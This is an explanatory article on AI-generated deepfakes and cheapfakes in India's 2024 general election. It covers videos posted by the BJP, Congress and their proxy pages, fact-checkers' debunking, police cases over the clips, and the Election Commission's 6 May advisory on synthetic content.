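# AI-generated videos in the BJP–Congress contest of India's 2024 general election

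## The election and the first AI videos from party accounts, to March 2024

AI-generated videos were a visible part of the contest between the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the Indian National Congress in India's 2024 general election. The two parties, and social media pages working for them, used software to put opponents' faces on other people's bodies and to make opponents appear to say or sing things they never had. Most of the videos were jokes that few attentive viewers would mistake for news footage, but a smaller number could deceive. Politicians and journalists often called all of them "deepfakes", along with edited clips made without AI.

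### The parties, the vote and the rules

The election filled the 543 seats of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. Newslaundry's *Lok Sabha polls* (2024) put the electorate at 96.88 crore (968.8 million) people. Polling ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, and the results came on 4 June. Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, led the Hindu nationalist BJP and was seeking a third consecutive term. Congress was the main opposition party, and its most prominent leader was Rahul Gandhi, a former party president. It campaigned in the INDIA bloc, an opposition alliance whose members did not always agree on who should contest which seats.

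The Election Commission of India, a constitutional body, runs national and state elections. Its Model Code of Conduct sets rules for how parties and candidates behave during a campaign. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Model Code of Conduct for the Guidance of Political Parties and Candidates* describes the Code as a set of norms that evolved with the parties' consensus. The Code applies from the day the Commission announces the election schedule, which was 16 March in 2024, until the election is over. Under the Code, parties should limit criticism of other parties to their policies, programme, past record and work, and avoid criticism "based on unverified allegations or distortion". A doctored video of a rival could break that rule. But the Code lacks the force of law, as The Goan notes, and depends largely on voluntary adherence. In January 2024 the Commission still had no specific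 guidelines on AI in campaigns.

### How the videos work

Three techniques recur in these videos. The first is the face swap, which uses pictures of one person to put their face onto a finished video of another. In the classic method, a neural network studies many images of both faces. It learns to reduce any face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting, and to redraw either person from that description. In each frame of the video, the software then redraws the original face as the second person's, pastes the new face over the old one and blends the edges. The body, gestures and background stay the same, and the new face blinks and grimaces when the original did. In *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity*, Ranka, Surana and colleagues (2024) observe that more numerous and varied pictures generally give a better result with one common family of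 models. This makes a much-photographed politician an easy subject.

Faults in face-swapped videos tend to show where the new face meets the original body. Anand's November 2023 guide for readers, *Spread Disinformation, Form Narratives*, lists blurred patches, inconsistent lighting, unnatural blinking and a head that stays straight while the body moves. A reverse image search can also find the original video, which is usually enough to show that the clip was altered.

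A voice-cloning model uses recordings of a person to reproduce what makes their voice recognisable, such as its timbre, pitch and accent. The user can type text for the model to turn into speech in that voice, or supply a recording of someone else speaking or singing. With a recording, the model replaces the voice but keeps the words, tune and timing. This is a common way to make a politician appear to sing.

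By late 2023, cloning a voice took little skill. Rizwan (2023), in *It's Easy To Clone PM Modi's Voice*, tried several consumer tools and cloned Modi's voice within seconds, although a listener could still tell it was fake. One product came with a ready-made Modi voice. Video tutorials linked to free online notebooks where users installed software, entered the words and uploaded a voice sample. When a clone is laid over old footage, the lips may not match the sound, but audio alone gives listeners fewer clues. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told Rebelo (2024), in *AI Voice Clones Used To Spread Disinformation In Madhya Pradesh 2023 Polls*, that people notice flaws in synthetic audio less readily than flaws in images, and that a noisy phone line can hide them.

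The remaining technique animates a still picture. The user supplies one image of the target and a video of somebody else moving, often dancing. The software follows the mover's body through each frame, redraws the figure from the still in the same positions and joins the frames into a new video. It replaces the whole person, so the maker needs no footage of the target. Realism suffers because the software has to invent what a single photograph does not show, such as how the person looks from the side and how their clothes move. *Meta Platforms Littered With Political Deepfakes Under The Garb Of Satire* (Chowdhury, 2024) describes one such tool, Viggle, and its usually unrealistic results. People used Viggle to make many of the videos of dancing politicians in April and May.

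### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

All three techniques make deepfakes in the strict sense: AI-made or AI-altered video or audio in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake misleads by ordinary means, such as a cut, a splice or a false caption, and can do just as much harm. Before the 2019 general election, somebody circulated a photoshopped picture of Gandhi next to a suicide bomber. Joyojeet Pal, who studies misinformation in India at the University of Michigan, gave that example in *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election* (Zaffar and Abdulla, 2024) and argued that the manipulation mattered, not the tool used.

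Even Modi used the word "deepfake" loosely. In November 2023 the prime minister warned journalists about deepfakes and cited a clip that appeared to show him dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance. *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip* (Naik, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I have been a victim of a deep fake video." More than a week before the warning, *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba* (Hazel Gandhi, 2023) had traced the video to Vikas Mahante, a Modi look-alike, who confirmed that it showed him at a Diwali event in Britain. The clip was a cheapfake, because the footage was real and only the claim that it showed Modi was false.

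Politicians could also use the word to disown recordings. In 2023 a BJP politician in Tamil Nadu released two audio clips in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister from a rival party, seemed to accuse party colleagues of corruption. Thiagarajan called the clips AI fabrications. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, experts who examined them found that the first might have been tampered with but the second was authentic.

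### Precedents, 2020 to 2023

The BJP made the first known use of deepfakes in an Indian election campaign. On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi voted for its state assembly, two 44-second videos of the party's Delhi president, Manoj Tiwari, spread on WhatsApp. Tiwari appeared to criticise the Delhi government in English in one and in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect, in the other, but he had recorded neither speech. Vice's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) reported that a communications firm, The Ideaz Factory, had trained a lip-sync algorithm on Tiwari's speeches to turn sounds into mouth shapes, and had then altered only the lips in an existing video. A dubbing artist provided the Haryanvi voice because the firm could not yet synthesise Tiwari's own.

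A BJP official told Vice that the videos had gone to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people, a figure that comes only from the party. The videos carried no disclaimer. A few recipients noticed something odd about the mouth, but the fact-checking site Alt News could not identify the videos as fake when Vice shared them. ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried* reports that after the story came out, the same official who had praised the technology called the Delhi BJP a "victim" of it. The Election Commission had no position, and its spokesperson said in *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond* (Chowdhury, 2020) that she knew of no such issue.

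The Tiwari videos used a leader to deliver his own party's message, but the fakes in the state elections of November 2023 targeted opponents. Rebelo sent four videos from Madhya Pradesh to two sets of experts, and both concluded that the audio was AI-generated. Each video combined old footage of a politician with a cloned voice that sounded nearly identical to the real one. Three showed the BJP's Shivraj Singh Chouhan doubting that the party would return to power, and the fourth showed Kamal Nath of Congress planning to scrap a popular welfare scheme. Party workers and supporters shared the videos, but Rebelo could not establish who had made them. Anand's colleagues ran another altered video of Nath through an automatic detection tool, but only two of its four results flagged a deepfake.

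At least one misleading video came from an official account. Before Telangana voted on 30 November, the state branch of Congress posted a clip on X in which K. T. Rama Rao, a leader of the rival BRS party, seemed to ask people to vote for Congress. Telangana Today's *Desperate Congress resorts to deepfake video on KTR* (2023) called it a deepfake and contrasted it with the original released by the BRS. The newspaper's tone was openly hostile to Congress, and an ordinary edit of the original could perhaps have produced the same result.

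Far more people encountered the technology as entertainment. In late 2023 Instagram users were making Modi "sing" Bollywood hits, and one cover drew 3.4 million views (Nover, *Deepfake it till you make it*). Aiyanna (2024) reported that clips pairing Modi with the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, set to songs in a synthetic Modi voice, drew millions more. By 28 November 2023 Congress's national account had mocked Modi's attendance at the cricket World Cup final with a song in his cloned voice, and the party's Telangana branch had posted a video of Modi working two other politicians like puppets, also with a song in the cloned voice. Nilesh Christopher, a journalist who covered AI in Indian elections, told New Lines Magazine that the musical clips "created social acceptance for such technologies being used in the political context" (*AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*).

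### The first exchange

On 20 February 2024 Congress posted a parody of "Chor" ("Thief"), a viral hit by the Indian singer Justh, on its Instagram account, which had about 6 million followers. The video put Modi's face over Justh's and used a clone of Modi's voice to sing new lyrics. Animated images showed Modi with the billionaire industrialist Gautam Adani. In the new lyrics, the thief is a business tycoon to whom Modi hands over ports, coal mines, forests and finally the country (Shah 2024, *The AI Factor in Elections*). Congress was accusing Modi of favouring Adani, whose group had acquired several airports, seaports and power plants since Modi took office in 2014.

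Both the face and the voice were synthetic, so the parody was a deepfake by the strict definition. It was hard to mistake for a real recording, because viewers would have had to believe that the prime minister had recorded a pop song about giving the country away, and many of them already knew the original. Some may still have been unsure, because Anand had noticed in the comments under the cruder Congress videos of 2023 that not everyone could tell real from fake. A commenter told Congress that it had clearly "won the meme fest". By late March the video had more than 1.5 million views.

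The BJP posted its montage on its verified Instagram account, which had about 7 million followers. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, an essay by Vandinika Shukla and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, presents it as the party's retaliation for "Chor". The video showed Modi campaigning in the streets, intercut with shots of supporters, and was set to an old patriotic Hindi song in the voice of Mahendra Kapoor, a celebrated singer who died in 2008. Zaffar and Abdulla report that someone had changed the words to praise Modi's achievements and that AI had recreated Kapoor's voice.

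Going by published descriptions, the montage used ordinary campaign footage, and only the singing was synthetic. It attacked nobody, but it was arguably easier to misread than the other video. An old-fashioned song over crowd scenes does not look like a joke, and a listener who knew Kapoor's voice but not when he had died could have believed that he had sung for Modi. Regular Instagram users had some reason to suspect AI, because AI versions of classic singers were already common there, as *AI Can Make Anyone Sound Like Mohammed Rafi* (Ghosh, 2023) had described.

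The BJP attacked Gandhi directly in its other video. It altered a speech that Tejashwi Yadav, a leader of the Rashtriya Janata Dal, a Congress ally, had given in the Bihar state assembly. Yadav had attacked Bihar's chief minister, Nitish Kumar, for deserting the opposition and rejoining the BJP's alliance. The BJP swapped Gandhi's face onto Yadav's and redirected the speech at Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal. Her party, the Trinamool Congress, had just named candidates for all 42 of the state's Lok Sabha seats, leaving none for its supposed partners. "You could have told us once, this time you didn't even say anything," Gandhi appears to complain, in Shah's translation.

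The video's political message was that the INDIA bloc was falling apart and that Gandhi had been the last to know. The face was synthetic, but the voice may not have been, since neither Shah nor Chowdhury mentions a clone and the line would suit Yadav's original grievance against Kumar equally well. This was the most plausible of the three videos because it showed a politician making a speech about a real quarrel. The setting gave it away, as Gandhi did not sit in the Bihar assembly and anyone who had seen Yadav's speech would have recognised the footage. A viewer who knew neither fact and saw the clip without the BJP's name on it might have believed it for a while.

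News from West Bengal probably prompted the BJP's face swap, since its joke depended on Trinamool's list of candidates. New Lines Magazine treats the face swap, rather than the montage, as the BJP's answer to the Congress video "Chor", but Chowdhury dates it to weeks after that video, which makes a direct reply doubtful.

"Chor" appeared 25 days before the Model Code came into force and about two months before voting began on 19 April. The face swap also preceded the voting, since Shah described it in an article of 24 March. Shukla and Schneier do not date the montage, but they say it answered "Chor"; if so, it probably appeared in the same weeks. Both parties posted these videos under their own names, whereas many of the AI videos of April and May came from proxy pages that did not disclose their party ties.

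## The videos of April and May 2024 and who posted them

Reporters and fact-checkers described many AI videos of politicians in April and May 2024, but they traced very few of the attacks to the main accounts of the BJP or Congress. Most of the documented mockery came from proxy pages, and ordinary social media users posted some of the best-known clips. Several of the fakes most likely to deceive voters have no known maker.

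### Official accounts

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, published the broadest look at party pages on 31 May, the day before the last phase of voting. In it, Chowdhury reported that political deepfakes had flooded Facebook and Instagram, on both official and proxy pages. The article's only two examples of attacks from official party accounts were the "Chor" parody and the BJP's face swap of Gandhi, both from before April. The newer attacks it described from party pages all came from proxies. Official accounts may have posted others, because Chowdhury gave examples rather than a count, and accounts can delete posts.

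BJP functionaries shared a proxy page's video of Arvind Kejriwal, Delhi's chief minister and leader of the Aam Aadmi Party, a Congress ally. A federal agency had arrested him on 21 March in a case about liquor licences. The 27-second clip combined AI images of Kejriwal playing a guitar behind bars with a clone of his voice singing a Bollywood song. The pro-BJP Instagram page Paltu Paltan posted it on 30 March. *BJP Functionaries Share AI Generated Audio, Images Of Kejriwal Singing In Jail* (Niranjankumar, 2024) reports that the social media head of the BJP's youth wing in Uttar Pradesh then posted it on X, and a local youth-wing page posted it on Facebook. Kejriwal had more than five fingers on each hand in some of the images, and the guards' faces blended into the bars.

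Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson, shared a fake endorsement by a film star on 17 April. The team of Vijay Vasanth, a Congress candidate in southern India, told Reuters that it had used AI to make a two-minute clip in which his dead father, a more popular politician, asked people to vote for his son (Reuters' *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (2024)).

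Official accounts also posted plenty of material that did not involve deepfakes. A picture of Modi as the Terminator drew over a million views on the BJP's X account, and The Business Standard's *Modi uses memes, music and selfies to woo India's young voters* does not describe it as AI-made. Waghre (2026) points out in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the party also used conventional animation for some of its harshest videos. Official accounts were also careless about accuracy in general. BOOM traced misinformation of all kinds to verified BJP accounts on X in at least 11 instances and to Congress accounts in at least 6.

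The Model Code was in force by then, which may help explain why the AI attacks came from proxy pages rather than official party accounts. A party cannot easily disown a post on its own account, but it could benefit from a proxy page's video without taking responsibility for it. This explanation is an inference from the dates, however, and the pages were older than the campaign.

### The proxy pages

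The Instagram page Paltu Paltan had about 164,000 followers and looked like the work of anonymous BJP fans. Niranjankumar (2024), in *How A BJP Hired Consultancy Is Running Troll Accounts Using YouTube Stars*, traced it to Varahe Analytics, a consultancy the BJP had hired to run social media campaigns for the election. Meta, which owns Instagram, requires political advertisers to supply contact details, and Paltu Paltan's entry in Meta's advertising library gave a Varahe email address. The page had spent about ₹651,000 (roughly $7,800) on Instagram advertising in the 90 days to 29 April, compared with just over ₹80,000 in the previous year and a half.

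A second page, Inse Na Ho Payega, had only 616 followers, but many viral face-swapped reels started there. In one reel from April, a motorcycle's number plate was visible for a few seconds. Niranjankumar looked it up in the government's vehicle register and found that the owner was a video editor at Varahe. Two performers who played politicians on the page listed Varahe as their employer on LinkedIn. An influencer who appeared on related pages said anonymously that the firm's social media team had approached them about the work, which was paid.

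Varahe had not answered BOOM's questions when the article appeared on 7 May. The advertising record is strong evidence of Varahe's link to Paltu Paltan, and the evidence about the employees makes its link to Inse Na Ho Payega hard to dismiss. This evidence does not show whether anyone in the BJP approved a particular video.

The network produced much of its output without AI. Niranjankumar linked 17 proxy pages to Varahe and found young performers from small towns acting in sketches across them. In one sketch, two Muslim men tell a Hindu that they will get half his property if Congress wins, a false account of the party's manifesto. An actor in a wig sometimes played Kejriwal's wife, Sunita, and Inse Na Ho Payega upgraded this comic routine by using software to put Sunita's face on an actress.

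By 31 May, Inse Na Ho Payega had made similar videos of Rahul Gandhi, his mother Sonia, Mamata Banerjee and the Delhi minister Atishi. Chowdhury found no AI label on any of them. The videos were plainly caricatures, with actors' bodies and exaggerated behaviour, and only a very inattentive viewer would have taken them for news.

Gandhi had long accused Modi of favouring Adani and another industrialist, Mukesh Ambani. During the campaign Modi claimed, misleadingly, that Gandhi had stopped doing so because the two men were now supporting Congress. Paltu Paltan then posted footage of Gandhi with a cloned voice, in which he seemed to confess that Adani and Ambani were helping Congress in the states it governed, so he could not speak about them. The text on the video read "Haters will say this is AI". Paltu Paltan also posted a clip of Kejriwal with the same text, in which his cloned voice said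 that he "hasn't lost the habit of doing scams".

The caption is a familiar internet joke, and people who know it would take it as a hint that the clip was fake. Others could take it as an assurance that the recording was genuine and that only the speaker's enemies would deny it. The Gandhi clip was also more believable than the face swaps because it supported something the prime minister had just said. Viewers could have taken it as evidence for a false claim, even though it was satire in form.

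Chowdhury also named two proxy pages on the Congress side. Badlaav Ki Aandhi ("Storm of Change") posted a video of Modi saying that devotion to nature could solve global warming. It then put his face on Albert Einstein, Isaac Newton and the Indian scientists C. V. Raman and A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, again without a label. Congress Express showed Modi dancing with Prajwal Revanna, a politician from a BJP ally in Karnataka who had left India and faced allegations of serial rape. Chowdhury does not explain how BOOM connected these pages to Congress, so the published evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence linking Varahe to the BJP pages.

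### The dancing politicians

Congress Express's video was part of a craze for Viggle, a free website that could produce such a clip within minutes from a photograph and a few prompts. The most popular template showed the target coming out on a concert stage and dancing in place of the American rapper Lil Yachty. BJP proxy pages used Viggle to make videos of Sonia Gandhi dancing over a bar counter and Rahul Gandhi dancing beneath a picture of George Soros, the American financier whom the BJP often accuses of meddling in India.

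Chowdhury judged the results unrealistic, but Reuters' *Dance videos of Modi, rival turn up AI heat in India election* warned that such clips had near-perfect shadows and hand movements and could mislead even experienced internet users. The borrowed movements do look natural, but few people would have believed that an elderly politician had taken over a rap concert.

One of these videos showed Banerjee on Lil Yachty's stage in a sari-like outfit. The soundtrack was her own speech attacking people who had left her party for the BJP. NDTV's *Enjoyed Seeing Myself Dance* quotes the message that police in Kolkata, the capital of the state she governed, posted on X in response: "You are directed to immediately disclose your identity including name and residence." They threatened legal action against anyone who refused. Business Today (2024) reported that two users had received notices and that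 the police later removed the demand. Shubham Ghosh's *Modi appreciates his AI dance video* describes a further notice, in which a cybercrime officer told the user SoldierSaffron7 to delete the clip or face "strict penal action". The user refused, telling Reuters, "They can't trace (me)." The police said the video could "affect law and order". By 31 May it was no longer online.

A user called Atheist_Krishna posted a Viggle video of Modi on the same stage, dancing in a smart jacket to an upbeat song. In the caption, quoted by Deccan Herald (2024), the user wrote that "THE DICTATOR" would not have them arrested for it. Modi reposted the video on 6 May. He said he had enjoyed seeing himself dance, and added, "Such creativity in peak poll season is truly a delight!"

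Modi's supporters cited the reply as proof that he was no dictator, while his critics called it a pose. Waghre reads it as one-upmanship over the Kolkata police, which fits the caption Modi reposted. The reply also did Modi little harm, because the video made the 73-year-old prime minister look lively and popular, whereas the one of Banerjee turned her own words into a joke. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) class the dancing-rapper image of Modi as promotional rather than derogatory. They also found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

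The repost was also the most prominent use of an AI video by an official account in these two months. Ghosh, citing Reuters, gives 30 million views on X for the Modi video and 1.1 million for Banerjee's. A review by the security company Nisos, *What India's Elections Can Teach Us About AI* (2024), gives 18.6 million for Modi's. The lower figure is the later one, so growth over time cannot explain the difference. Perhaps one count was for Atheist_Krishna's post and the other for Modi's repost.

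### Clips that could deceive

The best-known deceptive clip used real footage of Gandhi filing his nomination papers in Wayanad, Kerala, on 3 April. He signs documents and reads from a sheet of paper in front of officials and cameras, much as a politician might when resigning. A cloned voice says in Hindi that he is leaving Congress, is tired of pretending to be a Hindu for elections, and is going to his grandfather's house in Italy because Modi keeps sending corrupt people to jail.

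Nobody has identified who made the video. Nisos attributes the posts it found to BJP supporters, and NewsMobile (2024) found a copy on Instagram with the hashtag "bjpmembership". The video may have begun as a joke, since its wording is very close to BJP taunts about Rahul Gandhi, but not everyone took it as one. *AI Voice Clone Video Of Rahul Gandhi's Resignation Viral Online* (Hazel Gandhi, 2024) quotes an X user who shared it with the comment "Don't know whether this video is true or edited".

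Hazel Gandhi ran a reverse image search on stills from the clip and found the same scene in a post by The Hindu newspaper. A search for the event named in the caption led to a longer video on Congress's YouTube channel. In it, Rahul Gandhi reads, in English, the affirmation of loyalty to the constitution that candidates have to make. Factly's *A video morphed using AI-generated audio is shared* traced the clip to the same video and also found no news report of a resignation, which would have been front-page news.

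The original recording settled the matter, and the automatic detectors provided weaker evidence. Itisaar, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, estimated that the audio was fake. Another tool, AI or Not, put the likelihood that the audio was AI-generated at only 58%. The Quint's *Manipulated Video Shared to Claim Rahul Gandhi Resigned From Congress* reported the same figure from the same tool, so it is not independent confirmation. Without the original recording, a score like that would have left the question open.

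Accounts of the clip's reach differ widely. VOA (2024) said it "took social media by storm", but Nisos found that the two original posts had only about 9,000 and 3,000 views, despite the press attention. Those counts exclude copies on Instagram and any on WhatsApp, but much of the clip's fame may well have come from articles debunking it.

Late in April, Congress supporters shared a clone of Gandhi's voice taking the oath as prime minister, over music and shots of the Red Fort in Delhi. No such event had taken place, so fact-checkers had no original to find. Chowdhury (2024), in *Viral Audio Clip Of Rahul Gandhi Swearing In As PM Is AI-Generated*, separated the audio from the video and ran the audio through two detectors. Itisaar classed it as AI-generated, and the report from contrails.ai called it a "very cheap AI audio clone" with loud background music. Although the voice could have fooled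 a listener, the clip was more a supporters' fantasy than a hoax. Few could have believed that Gandhi had already been sworn in, because the caption said he would become prime minister on 4 June, the day of the count.

A clip that BOOM checked the week before was potentially more harmful, because it played on religious divisions and contained nothing absurd enough to give the fake away. It used a clone of Kamal Nath, the Congress politician whose voice had already featured in the Madhya Pradesh fakes of 2023. He seemed to promise Muslims land for a mosque and the return of Article 370, which had given Jammu and Kashmir special autonomy until 2019.

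Fake videos of the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, 30 and 41 seconds long, favoured Congress. The actors appeared to criticise Modi's record, and both videos ended with the Congress symbol and slogan. Adhikari (2024) found that the Singh video used footage of an interview with the news agency ANI in which he had praised Modi, and replaced his words with a voice clone. The two fakes drew more than half a million views in about a week, 438,000 of them on Paul's post of the Singh video. She told Reuters that she had thought the man was a look-alike, and that she did not want to delete the post even though X had labelled it "manipulated media". The post disappeared after Reuters contacted Congress.

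Reuters could not establish who had made either video. The Congress branding shows that they were meant to help the party, but anyone could have added it. Khan lodged a police complaint in Mumbai against unnamed people, and the state's cyber police later opened a case against an X user for allegedly uploading the Singh video (Tabla's *Deepfakes of stars hinder elections*), which does not establish who made it.

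### Meta's labels

Meta announced "Made with AI" labels in early April 2024, but Chowdhury found that only a few of the posts in BOOM's investigation carried any AI disclaimer. Meta's rules did not cover most of them. The company said it might add a more prominent label to content that created a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on a matter of importance", which a video of Sonia Gandhi dancing at a bar was unlikely to do. Meta did not explain what counted as high risk or commit to adding the label whenever a post met that standard.

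Another rule, from March, required disclosure of any "photorealistic image or video, or realistic sounding audio" that showed a real person saying or doing something they had not. Most of the face swaps and Viggle clips were too crude to fall under it. The cloned voices of Gandhi and Kejriwal on Paltu Paltan came much closer, since both were ordinary speech over footage of the man himself. But the rule was for advertisers, as Al Jazeera's *Before India election, Instagram boosts Modi AI images that violate rules* makes clear. It would have applied to the clones only if the page had paid to promote them, and BOOM did not report which posts the page's advertising money had gone to.

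Detection was a further obstacle. In a 2024 statement quoted in The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules*, Meta said that it would add labels when it found standard technical markers of AI in a file or when users disclosed that they had used AI. People running a page that hid its ties to a party had little reason to disclose their use of AI, and a video from a tool that left no marker could go undetected. The page's own caption, "Haters will say this is AI", did not plainly tell viewers that the video was AI-generated, as a label would have.

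## Complaints to the Election Commission and what it ordered

A party that wanted a rival's video taken down could complain to the platform, the police or the Election Commission, and the BJP and Congress sometimes complained to several of them at once. The best-documented complaints to the Commission were about clips made without AI, although the BJP called two of those clips deepfakes.

### The first complaints

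On 2 April, Congress complained to the Election Commission about a BJP advertising campaign, asking for the advertisements to be recalled and their makers punished. Jairam Ramesh, the party's head of communications, objected to the BJP's "repeated and malicious use of cropped and distorted videos", according to NDTV's *Congress Complains To Poll Body Against BJP's Ad Campaign, Seeks Its Recall*. Cropping is a cheapfake technique, and Ramesh did not mention AI. The Tribune reported a second complaint that day, about the BJP's attempts to link the Congress campaign to the financier George Soros.

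On 15 April, Srinivas BV, head of the Congress youth wing, posted a clip of Dinesh Lal Yadav, a film star known as Nirahua who was the BJP's candidate in Azamgarh, Uttar Pradesh. In it, Nirahua said that Modi and the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, had helped reduce unemployment by not having children. Amit Malviya, who ran the BJP's IT cell, called the clip a deepfake, and the party complained to the Commission about Srinivas, according to Free Press Journal. In a reply quoted by Alt News (2024), Nirahua said that the lips did not match the words and spoke of "cloning the sound with AI".

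The clip was genuine. When The Quint contacted Santosh Kushwaha, the journalist who had published it, Kushwaha confirmed filming it near Azamgarh at about 3 pm on 13 April. *Video Of BJP's Nirahua Is Not A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2024) had already rejected Malviya's claim on the day he made it. The Quint found no cuts, but BOOM's *Amit Malviya Falsely Claims Video Of BJP's Nirahua Is A Deepfake* (2024) reported that the version Srinivas posted had its parts in a different order. At worst, it was a cheapfake made from real remarks. The OECD's *Deepfake Video of BJP MP Sparks Political Controversy and Legal Action* (2024), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, still treats the clip as AI-made, based on news reports about the BJP's accusation.

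### The Amit Shah clip and the arrests

A more damaging clip spread in late April. In it, Amit Shah, the home minister and one of Modi's closest allies, seemed to promise that a BJP government would end "reservation" (quotas in public jobs and education) for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, the official names for the disadvantaged groups that benefit. Congress was telling voters that the BJP would abolish the quotas if it won more than 400 seats, and the clip seemed to confirm this. Congress's Jharkhand branch posted it on its official X account.

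Alphonso (2024), in *Video Of Amit Shah Promising To Scrap SC/ST/OBC Reservation Is Doctored*, used a television channel's logo in the clip to trace it to a speech Shah gave in Telangana in April 2023. In the speech, Shah promised to abolish the state's quota for Muslims and said the right belonged to Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Somebody cut the reference to Muslims and put the names of the other groups in its place. Every word was Shah's own, which makes the clip a cheapfake. It was probably more convincing than most of the campaign's AI videos because the face and voice were real.

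On 29 April a BJP delegation led by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the government's IT minister, complained to the Commission. According to Deccan Chronicle's *BJP urges EC to take action against Cong*, he told reporters that Congress wanted to derail the election "through a deep fake and morphed video". The written complaint also cited the fake endorsements by Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, which were in fact AI-made. According to Inc42's *BJP Asks ECI To Take Steps To Address The Rising Use*, the party described an "alarming rise in the use of deep fakes" and asked the Commission to make platforms detect and remove them. The BJP's own Instagram account had posted its face swap of Gandhi weeks earlier.

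Delhi Police, which answers to Shah's ministry, had already opened a case on 28 April after a complaint from the ministry's cybercrime centre. The Week (2024) reported that police summoned Revanth Reddy, the Congress chief minister of Telangana, and told him to bring the devices used to make or post the clip. The alleged offences included forgery, promoting enmity between groups and publishing a false statement to affect an election. None of them depended on the use of AI, so the mistaken AI label made little difference to the case. Revanth Reddy accused Modi of using Delhi Police to win elections, and a Congress spokesperson threatened similar cases against BJP members in states the BJP did not govern.

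*India election* (Vengattil, Sharma and Sadam, 2024) reports that by 5 May police in four parts of the country had arrested at least nine people for circulating the clip, including six from Congress's social media teams. Five were workers in Telangana, and a court quickly released them on bail. The Telangana High Court also barred coercive steps against several party workers there, according to SCC Online. Two men in Gujarat had received the clip on WhatsApp and shared it on Facebook, and a police official told The Pioneer that police were still looking for whoever had edited it.

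The most prominent person arrested was Arun Reddy, Congress's national social media coordinator, who was taken into custody on 3 May and granted bail ten days later. ThePrint reported that the main allegation against him was that he administered the WhatsApp group where the clip first appeared, and that the judge noted nobody had accused him of posting or circulating it. Delhi police arrested him again in June over old posts about Modi. According to Bar and Bench, a court found that arrest illegal the next day.

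Police in Uttar Pradesh made the same mistake about a clip in which Adityanath seemed to criticise Modi, calling it an "AI generated, deepfake". Niranjankumar (2024), in *Video Of UP CM Adityanath Questioning PM Modi Is Doctored*, found that the clip's maker had cut and pasted parts of a speech in which Adityanath was quoting an opponent. On 2 May the police arrested a man who had shared the clip. His post had drawn just over 3,000 views and 11 likes, and Vengattil and colleagues write that he faced up to seven years in prison.

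### The High Court and the advisory of 6 May

On 2 May the Delhi High Court heard a petition from Lawyers Voice, a lawyers' group, asking it to order the Commission to draw up guidelines against deepfakes. The judges declined, saying "We cannot draft a policy amid elections," according to The Tribune. National Herald's *Delhi HC disposes of PIL on deepfake videos* reported that they told the group to take its request to the Commission and asked the Commission to decide on it by 6 May.

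The group's counsel had suggested that officials certify political posts before publication, as they do political advertising in traditional media. The bench thought this impractical because politicians speak to voters in so many settings (Greater Kashmir's *Delhi High Court declines to interfere in deepfake video circulation case*). The judges remarked that the authorities should act against accounts that repeatedly posted fakes and publish their names (Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court "trusts ECI to act" on deepfake videos*).

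The Commission announced its response at 6.47 pm on 6 May, the last day the court had allowed and the evening before the third phase of voting. Its letter to party leaders, which the legal and tax website TaxGuru (2024) reproduces in full, refers to the court's directions and to "certain violations" of the Model Code on social media. The letter reminded parties of eight existing provisions and introduced no new law.

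| Provision | What it covers | Consequence stated in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, section 66C | Dishonest use of another person's password, electronic signature or other unique identifier | Up to three years in prison and a fine of up to ₹100,000 |
| Information Technology Act, section 66D | Cheating or impersonation by computer or communication device | Punishable, but no term given |
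| Representation of the People Act 1951, section 123(4) | False statements about a candidate's character, conduct, candidature or withdrawal that the speaker does not believe | A "corrupt practice" |
| Indian Penal Code, section 171G | False statements about a candidate's character or conduct, meant to affect the result | A fine |
| Indian Penal Code, section 465 | Forgery | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |
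| Indian Penal Code, section 469 | Forgery meant to harm a reputation | Up to three years in prison and a fine |
| Indian Penal Code, section 505 | Statements that promote enmity between classes | Up to three years in prison, a fine or both |
| Model Code, paragraph I(2) | Attacks on private life, and criticism based on unverified allegations or distortion | None |

The Election Commission then instructed parties not to post patently false or misleading information, impersonate anyone, demean women, use children in campaigns or show cruelty to animals. It also banned synthetic content that "reasonably appears to be authentic" but dishonestly or fraudulently deceives people. In a separate instruction, it told parties not to let their accounts circulate deepfakes that broke existing rules.

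Once such a deepfake came to a party's notice, the party had to take it down immediately, and within three hours at most. It also had to identify and warn the person responsible within the party. The Commission did not say who had to give notice or how to record when it was given. It also did not say whether a party that knowingly posted a deepfake had notice from the moment of posting, though that would be the natural reading.

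The accompanying press note, the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), made the rules sound stricter than they were. It left out the qualification about existing rules from the ban on deepfakes and applied the three-hour limit to all the forbidden content.

The Commission told parties to report unlawful posts, and fake accounts imitating their own, to the platform first. If the material stayed up, the party could go to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that hears appeals against platforms' decisions. Under the IT rules, the committee should try to decide within 30 days, but the votes were to be counted 29 days after the Commission issued these instructions.

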